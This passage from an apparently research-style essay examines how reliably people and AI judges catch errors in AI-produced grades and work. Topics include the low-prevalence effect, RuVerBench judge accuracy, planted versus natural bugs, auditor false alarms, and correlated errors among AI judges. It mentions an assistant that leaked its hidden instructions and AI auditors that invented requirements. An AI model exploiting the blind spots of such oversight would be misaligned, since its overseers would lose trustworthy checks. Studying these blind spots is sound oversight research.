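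However, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, including searches of luggage scans and medical images. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without one didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat exaggerated.

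A reviewer who misses more errors for this reason may still leave fewer behind. The table compares the invented reviewer with one who has the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.9) but objects less often:

| 1,000 verdicts, 20 of them wrong | Same rates as before | Objects less often |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 12 | 7 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 49 | 10 |
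| Errors after review | 57 | 23 |

Even with the best possible threshold for objecting, a reviewer with this sensitivity would leave between 18 and 19 errors, only slightly fewer than with no review. Objecting less often could still be worse where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

None of the experiments on AI grades described here varied how often the AI was wrong, so it's unclear whether reviewers shift in this way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers of grades seldom get. In some classification tasks without it, people do the opposite and widen the category as real examples become rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a wrong verdict might start counting debatable ones as wrong.

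People who know that errors are rare may miss more of them even when they get no feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what proportion of the cells were cancerous and, after practice, received no feedback. When that proportion was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

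Taking the majority answer of seven students didn't help, and seemed to make the misses slightly more common. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below 50%. Adding reviewers therefore makes things worse once each of them is more likely to miss an error than to catch it.

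Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical labeling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images that needed labels, but raised it to 50% in a separate stream of images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer also reduced misses. A grading tool could similarly mix in verdicts known to be wrong and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This may not be the best use of reviewers' time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses in their 60-person experiment to lapses of attention, so shorter sessions might help too.

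### How often current graders are wrong

An error rate of 2% is optimistic for difficult criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test called RuVerBench from 2,458 cases that people had already labeled. In each case, an AI judge reads a research report or the record of an AI coding session and decides whether it meets one criterion.

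One criterion required a coding assistant not to disclose its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key, but cited one of those instructions as the reason. An AI judge wrongly marked the criterion as met because the assistant had refused to reveal the key.

| RuVerBench | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (word pieces) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
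| Best AI judge | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. If the best judges are equally accurate on both, they are wrong about 5% of the time on reports and 11% on coding sessions. The models tested were from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers also removed ambiguous criteria, about 6% of the original set, which an ordinary rubric would still contain.

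The best AI judges roughly match the annotators, so a reviewer of similar ability who replaced every AI verdict with an independent one would hardly change the number of errors. To reduce errors, the reviewer has to know which verdicts to overturn. Peng and colleagues found that AI judges commonly accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and commonly add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. A reviewer can often spot an added requirement by comparing the AI's stated reason with the rubric, but has to read the work to see that the evidence is only partial.

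### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors make detection rates easy to calculate, but they can be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. Each design had a correct version, a version with a bug that an AI had made while writing the code, and a version with a bug planted by automatically changing one operation. Twelve AI reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out as a single oddity, while a natural bug is part of plausible-looking code written by a model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise found that AI systems that review scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

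Researchers can also make planted errors unusually hard. The contractors in the CriticGPT study favored bugs that an AI critic tended to miss. AI models found nearly all of the first errors Litvak planted in psychology papers, so Litvak added harder ones by deleting information. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. People, though, may find omissions about as hard to catch as other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

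Some planted errors aren't really errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 changes that an AI had made to scientific papers and judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors, and five ambiguous. A reviewer who reported all 33 valid errors and nothing else would appear to miss 17.5% of the 40.

Errors planted in grades are probably easier to catch than real ones. In the teaching-video experiment, a wrong score counted only if it was at least two points off on a five-point scale, and the score suggested to the Greek teachers was three points off out of ten. An AI grader's natural mistakes may also fall on items that people find hard. In the experiment on tutors' praise, even tutors without AI help did much worse on the messages that GPT-4 misjudged. Unaided fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment also did worse on the items the AI misjudged, but by a smaller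 margin. If researchers reverse verdicts at random, the errors will fall on an average mix of easy and hard items, and people will probably catch more of them than they would in practice.

FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, is a better starting point for future experiments. It has five groups of questions with long worked answers, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which answers were correct and identified the mistakes in the rest, so researchers can measure how often reviewers raise false alarms and how often they find the real flaw.

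The flaws have different origins, which can be compared. Models made the medical errors while answering questions chosen because they were hard for AI. Experts wrote the flawed answers to the science questions, and models produced the flawed solutions to the mathematics problems. The programming set also contains AI-written arguments about whether a program works. In some of these, the model correctly concludes that the program is faulty but misidentifies the fault, so an experiment could test whether people notice the mistaken reasoning. Recchia and colleagues mainly tested AI models, so the sets don't yet provide detection rates for people reviewing AI grades.

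### Reviewers' skill, and experts who trust the AI too little

Training and selection greatly affect reviewers' accuracy. For RuVerBench, the researchers picked the best of several professional annotation teams for each type of material and trained it further. On coding sessions, the hired team's balanced accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 86.2% for an internal group that followed the same guidelines. The researchers made the answer key by settling disagreements between the two groups, so mistakes shared by both groups went undetected.

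Careful checking was also slow. Annotation took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes of labor per criterion. The economics expert who checked FeedbackWriter's verdicts needed only about 22 seconds for each, but a student essay is far shorter than most of these records. Findings about reviewers who spend seconds on each item may not apply to checks that take minutes.

Several of the experiments found that people accept too many AI mistakes, but experts can also give good AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of chest conditions from X-rays. The radiologists saw some cases with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers scored the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

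The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved toward those predictions. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could make good use of information that the AI lacked.

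Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is present in half of all cases, and the radiologist and the AI each put its probability at 70% after seeing the same shadow. Treating the two opinions as independent means multiplying the odds:

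(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

If the AI has only noticed the same shadow, the probability should stay near 70%. In the researchers' model, this kind of double counting can make a radiologist less accurate than they would be working alone, whereas giving the AI too little weight can't do that by itself.

A person who reviews an essay grade could make the same mistake by treating an AI's "not met" as confirmation when both have overlooked the same paragraph. But the radiologists saw a probability and gave their own estimate, while most reviewers of AI grades see a finished verdict they can keep. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether expertise, the form of the AI's answer or the task explains why some reviewers accept too much of what the AI says and others too little.

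Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement would leave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. For grading, that would mean accepting some AI verdicts unchecked and having people judge others without seeing the AI's answer. This would work only if the AI's confidence showed which verdicts needed a person, and the evidence that it does is modest. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible verdict. On six of seven sets of graded criteria, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% to 70% of the time (chance would be 50%). On the seventh, confidence did not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones.

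### What current AI auditors find and invent

A reviewer can also use a current AI to look for errors in work that the reviewer couldn't easily check alone. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, published in November 2026, reports such tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. It read each item several times, and an item counted as flagged if any reading found a problem serious enough to block the work:

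| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 8 | 30.0% of 110 | 16.0% of 150 |
| Scientific code | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reports with consistently falsified results | 4 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables with planted faults | 4 | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The faulty short programs had already passed one set of tests, so the 30% applies only to bugs that those tests missed. A single reading caught 10.7% of them. Twenty readings by three models caught 48.2%, but also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

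The wording of the task also mattered. The auditor flagged 36.0% of the correct scientific programs when its instructions began with the one step that the code was meant to solve, but 68.7% when they began with the whole scientific problem. Some of its complaints were that a single step didn't solve the whole problem.

With the better wording, if 10% of a reviewer's programs were faulty, only about 18% of the flagged programs would actually be faulty. If 2% were faulty, that share would fall to 4%, and the reviewer would have to reject about 24 false flags for every correct one.

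The AI auditor did best on false results. In these reports, the same wrong number appeared in the program's log, the results file and the text, so an automatic check for inconsistencies found nothing. The auditor usually worked out the result from the code, and in one case it got 1 where the report gave 1,000. Of its 23 flags on false results, 21 correctly explained the fault and two relied on wrong calculations. A reviewer who gets the auditor's calculation can repeat it, but one who gets only a low score has to find the problem alone.

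Of the 12 supposedly clean reports that the AI flagged, eight had a real defect that the researcher had introduced by accident, so the false-alarm rate for reports partly reflects mistakes in the test.

False complaints are harder to reject when the AI knows more than the reviewer. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's test rejected correct hardware designs because they misapplied rules of the programming language, invented timing requirements, or objected to legal but unfamiliar code. When they correctly called a design buggy, they identified the real defect in 94% of their explanations. A reviewer who had checked several of those explanations would have good reason to trust the next one, but would need to know the programming language well to notice if it was false.

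### When a second AI makes the same mistake

A person could save time by checking only the verdicts on which two AI graders disagree, but that hides every mistake the graders share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would never have seen those errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amounted to 3.51 independent ones.

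Confident mistakes may be especially likely to recur across models. Rao and Callison-Burch examined how three ordinary language models judged the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of these answers may have been defensible, since the raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several human raters.

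RuVerBench reports a more encouraging result. When three of the strongest judges were compared in pairs, their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either judge, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The judges therefore shared more errors than expected by chance, but most of their errors were different.

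Sending only disagreements to a person can work well even if the graders share many errors. Suppose two AI graders are equally accurate and half of each one's errors are shared. The invented reviewer, with the original 60% and 5% rates, checks the first grader's verdict wherever the second disagrees:

| Per 1,000 verdicts | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the reviewer checks | 100 | 20 |
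| Wrong verdicts among them | 50 | 10 |
| Errors left after checking disagreements | 72.5 | 14.5 |
| Errors left after checking everything | 85 | 57 |

The reviewer catches fewer errors this way but changes far fewer correct verdicts to wrong ones. Half of the verdicts checked are wrong, so errors no longer seem rare. But half of all the errors never reach the reviewer, because both graders make them. If the second grader repeated 96% of the first one's errors, disagreements would reveal only 4% of them. The reviewer would also need to check a random sample of the verdicts on which the graders agree, to estimate how many errors they share. The example assumes that the reviewer's rates stay the same, but people who know that two AIs disagree may object more readily.

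### Which older findings depend on the model

Some results from the GPT-4 era depend mainly on how good the model was, and others on how people used its output:

| Finding | Depends mainly on | With a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who started from a GPT-4 review found no more planted issues | The model, whose reviews contained only 42% of them | Developers would start with more of the real issues |
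| Critiques gave no clear gain on competition code | The model, which couldn't spot the bugs | Current critics might help |
| Tutors who saw GPT-4's verdicts were less accurate than GPT-4 alone | Both | A more accurate grader would be harder to improve on |
| Contractors seldom added comments to CriticGPT's list | People | They would have less to add, but might still miss what the AI omits |
| Written reasons made tutors overturn fewer verdicts, right or wrong | People | More convincing reasons might strengthen the effect |

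The results of the 2026 experiment with Greek teachers depend even less on the AI model, because the researchers chose the incorrect score themselves and told some teachers it came from an AI.

People who check newer AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, behave similarly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions separately, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers weren't meaningfully more accurate. The display didn't grade each requirement, so this isn't a direct test of itemized grading.

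As models improve, reviewers may search less or object less often because they rarely find an error. An experiment could test this by giving one group of reviewers a set of AI verdicts with 10% wrong and another group a set with 2% wrong, with some of the same wrong verdicts in both sets.
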